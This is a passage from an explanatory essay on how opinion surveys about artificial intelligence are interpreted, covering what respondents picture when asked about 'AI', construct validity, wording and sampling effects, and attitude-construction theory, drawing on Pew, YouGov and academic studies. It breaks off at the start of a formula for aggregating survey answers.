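# What respondents picture when surveys ask about artificial intelligence

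## What a survey question about AI is meant to measure

Opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask the public what they expect from the technology, how they feel about it and how far governments should control it. Academics, polling firms, think tanks and governments run them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 1,872 questions from 218 studies, dating from 2014 to 2023, and argues that developers and policymakers could use the answers to guide their choices. It also warns that AI "is not just one thing". The term covers self-driving cars, chatbots and facial recognition, and even experts disagree about what it includes. Respondents therefore have to work out what a question about "AI" refers to, usually without help.

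The Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, has asked American adults one such question every year since 2021. In the June 2026 version, respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The question does not define AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 37% were equally concerned and excited and 9% were more excited.

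Suppose a retired machinist, a student and an accountant all get this question. The machinist thinks of a robot, a machine with sensors and motors that does physical work under the control of software. The student thinks of the feed on her phone, which is filled by a recommender system, software that uses data on past behaviour to select posts, films or products for a user. The accountant thinks of ChatGPT, a chatbot, which writes replies to what a user types or says. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The machinist answers "more concerned", the student "equally", and the accountant "more excited". A pollster would record three different attitudes, but the three might agree if they were asked about robots, feeds and chatbots separately.

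Real respondents differ in this way. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 29% of American adults think first of chatbots and 8% think first of robots or science fiction. Others named images and videos, search engines and many other things.

The attitude object of a survey question is the thing it asks people to evaluate, which in Pew's question is the increased use of AI in daily life. The referent is the system or kind of system that a respondent has in mind when answering. Pew words the attitude object the same way for everyone in its sample, but respondents supply their own referents.

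### How a referent gets into an answer

Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, in *Background Papers*, divide answering a survey question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant material, making a judgment and selecting a response. Even the answer to a plain factual question can go wrong at each step. People asked "Have you seen a doctor in the past two weeks?" may misunderstand the period, forget the visit, misdate it, or leave it out because it embarrasses them.

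The machinist first has to interpret "artificial intelligence". Listeners go well beyond the words they hear, filling gaps with what they already know. Tourangeau and colleagues cite studies in which even a common phrase like "energy crisis" had a wide range of meanings, and different kinds of people favoured different ones. The machinist spent his career beside welding robots, so his referent for AI is a robot. The words "daily life" narrow this a little, from a factory robot towards a machine that might one day work in his house.

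What a person remembers depends heavily on how they interpret the cue. In an example from Tourangeau and colleagues, a shopper who wrote "eggs" on a list, meaning candy Easter eggs, may later read it as hen's eggs and buy the wrong thing. The machinist, whose cue is "robot", recalls colleagues who lost their jobs and a film he disliked. He does not recall the phone map that routed him round a traffic jam this morning, though an engineer might well count that as AI.

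How a respondent gets from these memories to a judgment depends on the kind of attitude they hold. On topics they have hardly thought about, people probably recall one or two things, judge how good or bad each is, and combine those judgments, so the same person may answer differently next month. Someone with a ready-made stereotype can skip this process, because the category already comes with a typical member and a stored evaluation. Someone with a practical stake in the matter is more likely to go through the evidence in detail. Presumably, some respondents treat AI in each of these ways. What a respondent pictures as AI matters in every case, because it affects either which memories they combine or which typical member they base their judgment on.

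In the last step, the machinist chooses the answer option that best fits his judgment. He would quite like a robot that could lift heavy things for him, but he is uneasy overall, so he picks "more concerned". Pew will record that choice but not his thoughts about robots.

The four steps are best read loosely. Tourangeau and colleagues acknowledge that people skip some steps, or settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, notes that little research shows respondents going through the sequence at all, and Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, observe that rival models differ in their number of stages. Most of those models still include understanding a question, finding or constructing an answer, and reporting it, which is all that the point about referents requires.

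If anything, the main additions to the model make the problem look worse. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, considers the four-step approach still useful but says it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. Respondents often settle for an adequate answer. They also treat the interview as a conversation, so they assume that if they are asked a question, they should be able to answer it. Martin explains that when the object is unfamiliar, many people use the wording and the surrounding questions to construct a plausible meaning, and then answer based on that meaning. The machinist's robot is a cooperative guess at what Pew wanted to know, and telling him to pay closer attention would not change his guess.

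### Constructs and construct validity

A survey question about AI is usually meant to measure some attribute of the respondent, such as concern about AI. Psychologists call this attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An engineer can check a temperature sensor against a trusted thermometer, but no such standard exists for anxiety or concern about AI, so researchers have to combine many partial pieces of evidence to show that a question measures the intended construct.

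In their worked example, scores on an imaginary test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible. These results support interpreting X as a measure of proneness to anxiety rather than ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting the answers as a measure of the intended construct.

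Another of their examples, closer to opinion polling, is a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave supported by showing that church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. A similar check for AI would test whether people who refuse to use AI products score as more concerned than people who pay for them. If they did not, there would be reason to doubt that the question measures concern. But passing the check would not solve the referent problem, because refusers and subscribers may well have different systems in mind.

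Messick added in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the test itself. We therefore can't judge whether Pew's question is valid until someone says what the 52% is supposed to show. Concluding that about half of American adults would choose that option if Pew asked them requires a good sample and little else. Treating the figure as a judgment of the AI systems now in use requires evidence that respondents had those systems in mind. Treating it as a wish for tighter regulation requires further evidence connecting respondents' feelings to the policies they want. There is little evidence for these broader interpretations. Dreksler and colleagues found that most constructs in general polls about AI have not been tested much for validity or reliability.

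According to Messick, an interpretation can fail in two main ways. One is that the measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Pew's question covers only AI in daily life, so a woman who loves her phone's assistant and dreads autonomous weapons could truthfully say that she is more excited than concerned. Anyone who used her answer to measure her concern about AI in general would miss her dread of those weapons.

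The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores pick up something besides the construct. Messick's standard example is a test of subject knowledge written in such difficult prose that poor readers lose marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, in which job candidates paste a test task into an AI assistant and send back its reply, so the score measures the assistant. In an opinion survey, the referent can cause a similar problem. If the machinist and the accountant hold identical views about every system and answer differently only because one pictured a robot and the other a chatbot, the difference in their answers doesn't reflect a difference in concern. Similarly, a gap between old and young respondents might come from the referent mix, meaning the shares of each group that answer with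 each kind of system in mind. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing across groups and years.

Messick also conceded that people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of a broader construct that some teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, what respondents picture when they hear "AI" can be a contaminant or part of the construct, depending on the survey's purpose. A company deciding whether to print "AI" on a box wants to know how people react to whatever the term brings to mind, so the mixture of pictures is part of what it should measure. A regulator drafting rules for chatbots wants opinions about chatbots, so any answer about robots is noise. When pollsters publish figures, they seldom say which construct they meant to measure.

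### A different object, a different emphasis, different answer options

When two polls on AI disagree, commentators tend to blame "the wording", a term that covers at least three separate changes. The right conclusion depends on which of them was made.

A person's answers about AI may differ because the questions are about different things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the questionnaire for a survey that February, has questions about plain "AI" as well as chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", thermostats that learn a household's heating patterns and doorbells that recognise a parcel. Someone can like the thermostat and dislike "AI" without either answer being a mistake. What respondents think a question is about can also change while its wording stays the same. In an experiment that Martin describes, support for an obscure "monetary control bill" rose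 when the question came after several about inflation, presumably because respondents inferred that the bill would fight inflation. Surveys about AI run the same risk whenever a question about robots or chatbots comes just before a general one.

Emphasis framing keeps the object of a question the same but stresses some of its benefits or risks. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a law should require people to lower their heating in a serious fuel shortage. One version included the argument against it that such a law would be too difficult to enforce. In their experiments, counterarguments like this consistently moved answers towards the side they supported, although the proposed law was the same. A question about facial recognition at airports could likewise mention shorter queues or mistaken identifications. But mentioning mistaken identifications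 could also change the object, by leading some respondents to picture police cameras instead of airport gates.

Answer options can change results even when a question's object and emphasis stay the same. Schuman and Presser also asked what the most important problem facing the country was. Just as the survey began, a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. When people answered in their own words, one in five named food and energy shortages. When they chose from a list without that option, only one respondent volunteered it.

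Middle options matter a great deal in questions about AI. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Office for National Statistics survey of British adults in which those who saw more risks than benefits in AI outnumbered those who saw more benefits than risks by two to one (28% to 14%), but the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal. Pew's questions also differ in whether they offer "not sure". Its February item on AI's effect on society over 20 years has that option alongside five grades from very positive to very negative, but the online version of the excited-or-concerned item does not. People with no opinion can skip that item or choose an answer, and "equally" is probably the easiest choice. A question about jobs in the same June survey did offer "not sure", and McClain and Park report that 14% chose it.

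### What random assignment and random sampling can establish

Researchers test whether wording matters with a wording experiment, in which they split a sample at random and give each part a different version of the same question. The groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. In the most famous example, recounted by Martin, half the respondents were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech was more than 20 percentage points higher with "forbid". Donald Rugg first found the effect in 1941, and later researchers replicated it in the United States and Germany.

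In a probability sample, people are selected at random and everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which allows a researcher to generalise from the sample to the country. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the sampling for its June survey. Pew mails invitations to a random sample of households from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join its panel. It then weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party and other traits. Of the panelists whom Pew sampled in June, 86% responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Many surveys on AI do not select people at random. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 18% of surveys had probability samples, and 43% recruited people online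 without quotas or adjustments.

With 3,488 respondents, Pew's margin of sampling error was 1.8 percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and Pew Research Center cautions that question wording can add error or bias. The change from "allow" to "forbid" moved answers by more than ten times that margin. Pew can weight its sample to match the census on age and education, but not on what people picture when they hear "AI", because it has no population data on that.

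## What people say AI is and which systems they count as AI

Researchers use two kinds of survey question to find out what people think AI is. One asks what comes to mind first. The other lists technologies and asks which of them use AI, so it measures how people classify systems. The same person can answer the two quite differently. For example, a woman who watches Netflix every evening may tick film recommendations on the list but not think of them when a pollster says "AI".

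Most opinion questions about AI don't list examples. Respondents' unprompted first associations are therefore a better guide to what they picture when answering than classification questions, which give them examples to judge. *Mapping Mental Representations With Free Associations*, a tutorial for psychologists, recommends association questions partly because respondents can mention things the researchers never thought to list. But someone then has to sort thousands of short answers into categories, and the choice of categories affects the totals. A first association is also only a guess at what someone pictures when answering another question. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may well picture a warehouse robot instead when a question mentions factory jobs.

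### From robots towards chatbots

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports on a survey of 1,078 members of a British online panel. The survey asked the 85% who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. According to the abstract, 42% of respondents offered a plausible definition and 25% thought that AI meant robots, but both figures are shares of the 622 people who wrote an answer. The 156 who mentioned robots were about 14% of the whole sample, and a person can mention robots without believing that AI means robots. The standard for a plausible definition was also fairly generous, since an answer qualified if it described computers doing something mental, such as learning or making decisions.

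Asking people to describe AI probably draws out definitions more than pictures. *Allied Health Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* covers a similar question put to health workers, and classes 44% of their 220 responses as computers with intelligence and only 4% as robots. The low figure for robots is weak evidence about the public, because these respondents were professionals thinking about their own workplace. But many of their answers, such as "intelligence created by a machine", resemble dictionary definitions, which don't reveal which machine the person had in mind.

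Cave and colleagues counted 36 answers from British respondents that expressed only anxiety, such as "creepy". These respondents seem to have reacted to the term emotionally before picturing any system.

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey repeated about once a year, asks online respondents to type "one word that best represents how you feel about" AI. Although "robot" doesn't really describe a feeling, it was the second most common answer in summer 2022, at 7.3% (228 of 3,132 valid answers). Its share fell to 4.4% in August 2023 (151 of 3,453) and 3.2% in summer 2024 (103 of 3,225). This is the only series on first associations that repeats the same wording in the same country.

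The UK government suggests that as people have taken up chatbots, their understanding of AI may have moved from sensational ideas to more realistic ones. That could be right, but between 2022 and 2024 "scary" also rose from 9.3% of answers to 13.8%, and "worried" from 5.5% to 9.0%. Perhaps people who had no particular feeling about AI in 2022 gave the first noun that came to mind, and by 2024 they had a feeling to report. "Robot" would then become a rarer answer even if just as many people still pictured one.

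In the United States, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens in August 2023 what first came to mind when they thought of AI, both in their own words and from a list of ten options. From the list, 20% chose robotic automation systems, 13% chose text-generation tools and 10% chose customer-support chatbots. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to choose text generation. Robotics came top partly because the list split software that writes replies into two options, text generators and support chatbots, which together drew 23%. With a margin of error of about four points, the gap between that 23% and the 20% for robotics is too small to show which was ahead. In the open answers, which YouGov analysed with the help of AI, the most common themes were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants.

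Two and a half years later, chatbots had a clear lead. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind", and 29% named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction. Another 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content) or the language models behind chatbots. If the people who named images and videos meant ones made by AI, about two in five American adults think first of software that generates content.

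Among the remaining answers, the internet or technology in general accounted for 4%, and negative views of AI that named no system accounted for another 4%. Search engines made up 3%, while virtual assistants, social media and news made up 2% each. Medicine, customer service, scams and a few other topics each had about 1%, and driverless cars had less than half a percent. Nearly a quarter of the sample either gave an answer that fitted no category (16%) or gave no answer (8%), so any estimate of what Americans think of as AI is substantially incomplete.

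These answers were probably more natural because Pew Research Center had removed a primer, a definition or list of examples that respondents see before they answer. Until 2025, Pew asked how much people had heard about AI only after telling them that it learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". If the primer had still come just before the association question in 2026, the mention of speech and pictures might have led some people to think of voice assistants or photo software.

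In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) include brand names as well as the general word in the chatbot category, and films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the robots and science fiction category. The computer in *2001* runs a spaceship and talks to the crew, but it has no body. Someone who named that film may have pictured something closer to ChatGPT than to a welding robot, and would still have counted towards the 8%.

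### What people compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but included only people who had chosen to join the site. After discarding 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

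A language model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program then grouped metaphors with similar numbers into 50 clusters, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines (9%), assistants and robots (8% each) and computers (7%). Participants also compared AI to libraries, genies, children and pets, and 0.5% compared it to a thief.

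When people describe AI with a metaphor, the system they have in mind often has to be inferred. One participant compared AI with Google, explaining that you type in a question and find your answer, so they evidently had a chatbot in mind. The many people who described a personal assistant or a genie were presumably thinking of something that responds to requests. "Robot" is harder to interpret because it could be the system a person pictured or only a comparison, as in the answer that AI is like a "robot that tries to think".

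This ambiguity matters when interpreting the trend. Cheng and colleagues found that robot metaphors became more common over the period, with a correlation of about 0.7 between their monthly share and time, but the word "robot" became rarer in the British tracker between 2023 and 2024. The correlation shows how steadily the share rose, but not by how much. Metaphors of AI as an assistant, teacher or friend also became more common, while computer and search engine metaphors became less common.

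To estimate how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers also had a language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". The share of metaphors judged human-like in this way rose by 34%. Americans may have been talking about robots more because they were coming to see chatbots as more like people. This is a guess, though it would fit with the British decline. Different people answered each month, and Cheng and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether using AI changed anyone's metaphor.

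### Why the robot figures do not make a clean trend

| Survey | What respondents had to do | Share giving robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK, 2019 | Describe AI to a friend | 25% of answers |
| UK government, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Type one word for how they feel about AI | 7%, 4% and 3% |
| YouGov, US, August 2023 | Pick what comes to mind first from ten options | 20% |
| Cheng and colleagues, US, 2023 to 2024 | Give a metaphor for how AI works | 8% |
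| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | Name the first type of AI that comes to mind | 8%, including science fiction |

The apparent fall in robots' share of answers between the first and last rows, from a quarter in 2019 to a twelfth in 2026, could come entirely from the change of survey. The two surveys were run in different countries and set respondents different tasks. In August 2023, the British tracker gave 4% and YouGov gave 20%. Those surveys also differed in country and task, and the differences produced a 16-point gap in a single month, nearly as large as the 17-point fall over seven years.

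The evidence for the rise of chatbots is stronger. Nobody could have named ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, and by 2026 chatbots led every other category in the United States by more than 20 points. Robots have probably become a less common answer as a result, since each person can give only one first association. The size of that decline is unknown because nobody asked a comparable sample the 2026 American question before ChatGPT came out.

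### Which systems people class as AI

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. Before giving any definition of AI, they showed respondents ten technologies and asked which, if any, used "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "robotics" or "machine learning" (methods by which software learns patterns from data). Each respondent saw only one of these terms, chosen at random, so only about a quarter were asked about AI. *Appendix B* to their report gives the full results, which are rounded here to whole percentages.

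| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots that interact with people | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% | 36% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% | 65% | 49% | 58% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
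| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

An AI researcher in 2018 would probably have ticked nearly all ten items. The public mostly picked machines that talk or steer themselves, and passed over software that runs in the background of a website. While 64% thought that social robots used AI, only 40% thought that industrial robots did, even though 68% of the people asked about robotics ticked industrial robots. This suggests that people who answered "robot" in the 2019 British survey were more likely to be picturing a social robot than an industrial one.

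Respondents did not follow the textbook definition either. Computer scientists usually treat machine learning as a branch of AI, so anything that uses it should count as AI. Yet 38% said that Netflix or Amazon recommendations used machine learning, while only 28% said that they used AI. The gap for Google Search was similar. With about 500 people in each group, these differences are too large to attribute to chance. Respondents seem to have associated "machine learning" with software that learns a user's habits and "AI" with something grander.

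In *Appendix C*, Zhang and Dafoe formally tested whether the term made a difference. For each technology, they checked whether the four groups ticked it at different rates, using a strict threshold because they were running ten tests at once. The groups differed on every technology except social robots, which roughly six in ten people ticked whichever term they saw.

All of these percentages are probably too low. A third of the people asked about robotics did not tick industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots". According to *Appendix C*, people who seemed inattentive, judging by how long they took over the survey, ticked fewer boxes. The 28% for recommendations is therefore better compared with a practical maximum of about 65% to 70% than with 100%. On that scale, fewer than half of the attentive respondents would still have recognised recommender systems as AI.

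### Later tests of recognition

Four years later, the public seemed to know much more. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) gave 11,004 American adults a six-question quiz in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. 64% correctly said that product recommendations based on past purchases use AI, and 57% said the same of music playlist recommendations. The hardest question was about sorting spam email, which 51% answered correctly. Three in ten got all six right, and the average score was 3.7.

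The share of respondents who identified recommendations as AI apparently rose from 28% to 64%, but most of that rise may come from the question format. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had to decide about each technology separately and could skip any of them. The quiz offered four options with one right answer, plus "not sure". In the question on health devices, the alternatives to a fitness tracker were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. Someone with only a vague idea of AI could rule those out, and someone guessing at random among the four had a one in four chance of being right.

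A second YouGov poll from August 2023 gives some idea of how much this matters. YouGov asked whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI, with no wrong options to eliminate, and 46% said yes to a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep. In Pew's quiz, 68% had picked a similar tracker. But more people recognised a chatbot that answers customers' questions in the YouGov poll (76%) than in the quiz (65%). YouGov used volunteers from its own panel and Pew a random sample, which may explain part of both gaps. Eight months of news about ChatGPT very likely also helped people recognise chatbots, but would not have helped with fitness trackers.

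The ability to recognise AI differs a lot between groups. Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got all six questions right, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. Of adults under 30, 75% recognised customer-service chatbots as AI, but only 45% of those aged 65 and over did. Some of these gaps may reflect confidence as well as knowledge. For instance, men outscored women, but women were more likely to choose "not sure" on every question, and people who guess instead will sometimes be right.

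The polling firm Gallup compared what people say about their use of AI with the products they use. In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese reports on a survey of nearly 4,000 American adults in late 2024. When asked whether they had used a product with AI in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. The survey also asked about six everyday products: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather apps, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Almost everyone (99%) had used at least one of them that week, and half of those who had answered "no" had used five or six.

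Maese concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans don't realise that they use AI. This depends on counting all six products as AI, and the study defines AI broadly, as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A weather app may get its forecast mainly from a physical simulation of the atmosphere, and someone who refuses to call that AI is not obviously mistaken. Virtual assistants are a better test, because most people in 2018 already classed them as AI, but 35% of those who said they had not used AI had talked to Siri, Alexa or something similar that week. Some of them may not regard an assistant as AI. Others probably would if asked, but did not think of it when they heard the general question. Gallup's figures don't show how many people were in each group.

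Smart doorbells show the same difference between what people class as AI and what comes to mind when they are asked about it. After Pew Research Center explained in 2026 that some doorbells use AI to recognise people and parcels, 18% of adults said they had one. In the same survey's association question, respondents mentioned doorbells and other home devices too rarely for these to have their own category.

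### Where the pictures come from

There is little direct evidence for the common view that films shape what people picture as AI. Only 14 of the 622 British answers that Cave and colleagues analysed mentioned fiction. Every specific work was a film or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* was the most common, with six mentions, while *The Terminator* had two. The American figure of 8% for robots and science fiction in 2026 doesn't show how many people named a film, because it also includes people who simply said "robots".

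A film can influence how respondents picture AI even if they don't mention it. Few people have met a humanoid robot, so those who picture one must have got the image from somewhere else. Cave and colleagues also asked which stories about AI people had come across in the media or in conversation, and 44% knew the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans. The idea was less familiar to people with lower incomes and less education (39%) than to those with higher incomes and more education (47%). This surprised the researchers, since if popular media were spreading the idea, it might be best known among readers of British tabloids, which often illustrate AI news with a Terminator.

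Personal use is a more promising explanation for what people have pictured in recent years. In the YouGov poll, younger adults thought of text generators where older ones thought of robots, and use of such tools falls with age. In the UK, the government's department for science and technology (DSIT, 2026) found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the past three months, but only 8% of those aged 85 and over. In the British tracker, mentions of "robot" declined while monthly personal use of chatbots rose from 34% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. These findings are consistent with people picturing what they use, though younger and older adults also differ in other ways, including the films they grew up with.

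How widely people use a type of AI does not fully explain how often it comes to mind first. Half of American adults told Gallup in 2024 that they had used a virtual assistant in the past week, but in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey only 2% named virtual assistants as the first type of AI that came to mind. In the same survey, 60% said they read AI summaries above their search results, but only 3% named search engines. While 49% of adults use chatbots, 29% named them first. At least 20% therefore use chatbots but did not name them first, though some of them may have said "generative AI" and meant much the same thing.

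What people hear about AI may matter as much as what they use. Companies have sold ChatGPT as artificial intelligence from the start but introduced Siri as an assistant, and journalists have used the same labels. Gottfried and colleagues report that 87% of Americans had heard at least a little about chatbots by 2026, up from 72% in 2024, so many people who never use a chatbot could still name one. Pew asked the same 5,119 people about their first association with AI and their chatbot use. Comparing users with non-users would be an easy first test of these explanations, but Gottfried and colleagues give only the totals.

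### Agents and data centres

AI companies spent much of 2025 and 2026 promoting agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In February 2026, fewer than one respondent in 200 gave an answer that Pew Research Center coded as referring to agents. The coding may undercount people who think of agents, because many agents are offered inside a chatbot's app and under its name. A programmer who leaves Claude to work through a task for an hour may well answer "Claude", and would then be counted among the people who think of chatbots.

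The Pew Research Center results have no category for data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, although these have become a subject of local politics. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 65% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Quinnipiac asked about data centres directly, so its poll doesn't show whether people think of them unprompted.

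In the open answers in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, dozens of respondents, disproportionately younger women, mentioned water use, electricity or data centres when they wrote about AI's future. These worries don't show what respondents picture first, since someone can worry about the power grid and still think first of ChatGPT. If data centres do become a common first association, some answers to general questions about AI will partly reflect concerns about electricity bills.

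Pollsters may help spread newer ideas of what AI is. In April 2026 a YouGov survey asked Americans how often they used AI tools, and gave chatbots, recommendation systems, voice assistants and agents as examples. The question would have introduced AI agents to any respondents who had not heard of them, before they answered the rest of the survey.

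## How the picture in mind changes the answer

If people liked chatbots and robots equally, it would hardly matter which of them a poll respondent had in mind. *Attitude Construction* (Schwarz, 2007) explains that a judgment stays the same when a person replaces one piece of information with another that is just as favourable. What people picture can therefore change a poll result only if they feel differently about different systems and those feelings carry over to "AI" as a whole. Psychologists have studied this carry-over for decades, often in judgments of politicians, and have found that it can shift an answer in either direction.

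### Good and bad examples

Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, use their inclusion/exclusion model to explain why an example can move a rating in either direction. In the model, a person who evaluates something forms two mental representations on the spot, one of the thing and one of a standard to compare it with. Both contain whatever comes to mind most easily, because people stop searching their memory once they have enough to answer. A bad example lowers the rating if the person counts it as part of the thing, but raises the rating if they use it as the standard.

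In one experiment, Germans who had just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but rated every individual politician on the questionnaire as more trustworthy. The disgraced politician made politicians as a group look worse because he belongs to that group. When respondents judged another individual politician, he could only serve as a comparison, which made that politician look honest.

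Suppose a woman has just read about a driverless car that hit a cyclist. By this logic, she should rate AI in general lower than she would have the day before, but rate the translation app on her phone higher, because she now has something worse to compare it with.

When people judge a category, they may leave out some of the examples that come to mind. Schwarz and Bless describe a study in which all participants saw the same list of television shows. Those who picked out two good shows as typical of television later rated television in general more favourably than those who picked out two as exceptions. The same could happen with AI. Only 28% of the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe asked in 2018 classed Netflix or Amazon recommendations as AI. The others could love their recommendations without thinking any better of AI.

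A survey's own questions can also change which examples people include in their picture of a subject. *The Construction of Attitudes* (Schwarz and Bohner, 2001) describes an example involving Colin Powell, a highly respected American general. People rated the Republican Party more favourably after a question about which party he had joined, and less favourably after a question about which party had offered him a presidential candidacy that he turned down. Both questions brought Powell to mind, but the second reminded people of his distance from the party. In a survey about AI, asking which products use it may lead people to count products they like as examples of AI, and so to rate AI higher later in the survey.

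Respondents also avoid repeating themselves. In another study that Schwarz and Bless describe, people rated their marriage and their life in general. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first, because marriage was then on people's minds. But when a joint introduction presented marriage and life in general as two areas of interest, the correlation fell to 0.18. People apparently took "life in general" to mean the rest of their life. Similarly, a respondent who has just answered three questions about chatbots may answer a question about AI with chatbots in mind, or may assume that the pollster now wants to hear about other kinds of AI.

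Culture may affect how an answer to a specific question influences the answer to a general one that follows. German students' ratings of their studies and of their life in general correlated more strongly when the question about studies came first (0.78, against 0.53 in the other order). Chinese students' ratings correlated less strongly when it came first (0.36, against 0.50). If the pattern holds for AI, asking about chatbots before AI in general could make opinions of chatbots count for more in the general answer in Germany and for less in China.

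According to the model, any single example matters less to someone who can think of many others. The disgraced politician did less damage to participants' opinion of politicians in general when they also had some trustworthy ones in mind. People who know only one or two things about AI should therefore be the easiest to sway with a news story.

### Averaging what comes to mind

In the attitude representation theory of the psychologists Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, as Schwarz summarises it, an attitude is a set of possible reactions, and the situation affects which of them a person draws on. According to the theory, people answer consistently when similar things come to mind each time, and they act in line with their answers when what they meet resembles what they pictured. In one study, participants' ratings of former substance abusers predicted their behaviour towards one such person better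 when that person's description matched how they had pictured the group two weeks earlier.

The retired machinist pictures a welding robot, so the theory implies that his answer of "more concerned" is a better guide to how he would treat a robot in a shop than to whether he would use ChatGPT. If he starts to picture a chatbot instead, and likes chatbots, he will sound less concerned even though he dislikes robots as much as ever. Lord, in *Houses Built on Sand*, connects the stability of people's examples with how easily their attitudes change.

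These accounts assume that examples come to mind without prompting. Sia (1996), in *Activation of exemplars and characteristics*, tested this for categories of people with ambiguous anagrams, fill-in-the-blank tasks and response times, and all three methods supported it. In a study of products, Loken, Joiner and Peck (2002), in *Category Attitude Measures*, had students rate eleven charities or eleven candy bars for how good each was and how typical of its kind. They multiplied the two ratings for each item, then added up the results for each student. This score correlated moderately with the student's overall attitude to charities or candy bars, and the five or seven most typical examples predicted that attitude about as well as all eleven. If attitudes to AI work the same way, a few typical systems such as ChatGPT could account for much of the general rating. However, the study did not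 directly test whether the examples cause the overall attitude, and a student who loves candy bars in general may rate each one generously for that reason.

Respondents call to mind reasons as well as AI systems. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) treats survey answers as averages of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Most people hold reasons on both sides, recall only some of them, and are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. One teacher in their survey wanted more government spending in May because the country faced an educational crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted less because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

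Two people who both picture ChatGPT may well give opposite answers if they think of different things about it. One might remember the letter it helped her write to her landlord, and the other a nephew who can't find work as a translator.

### The arithmetic of one survey

These theories describe what happens in one person's head, while a poll reports a total for many people. A simple formula connects the two:

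T = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

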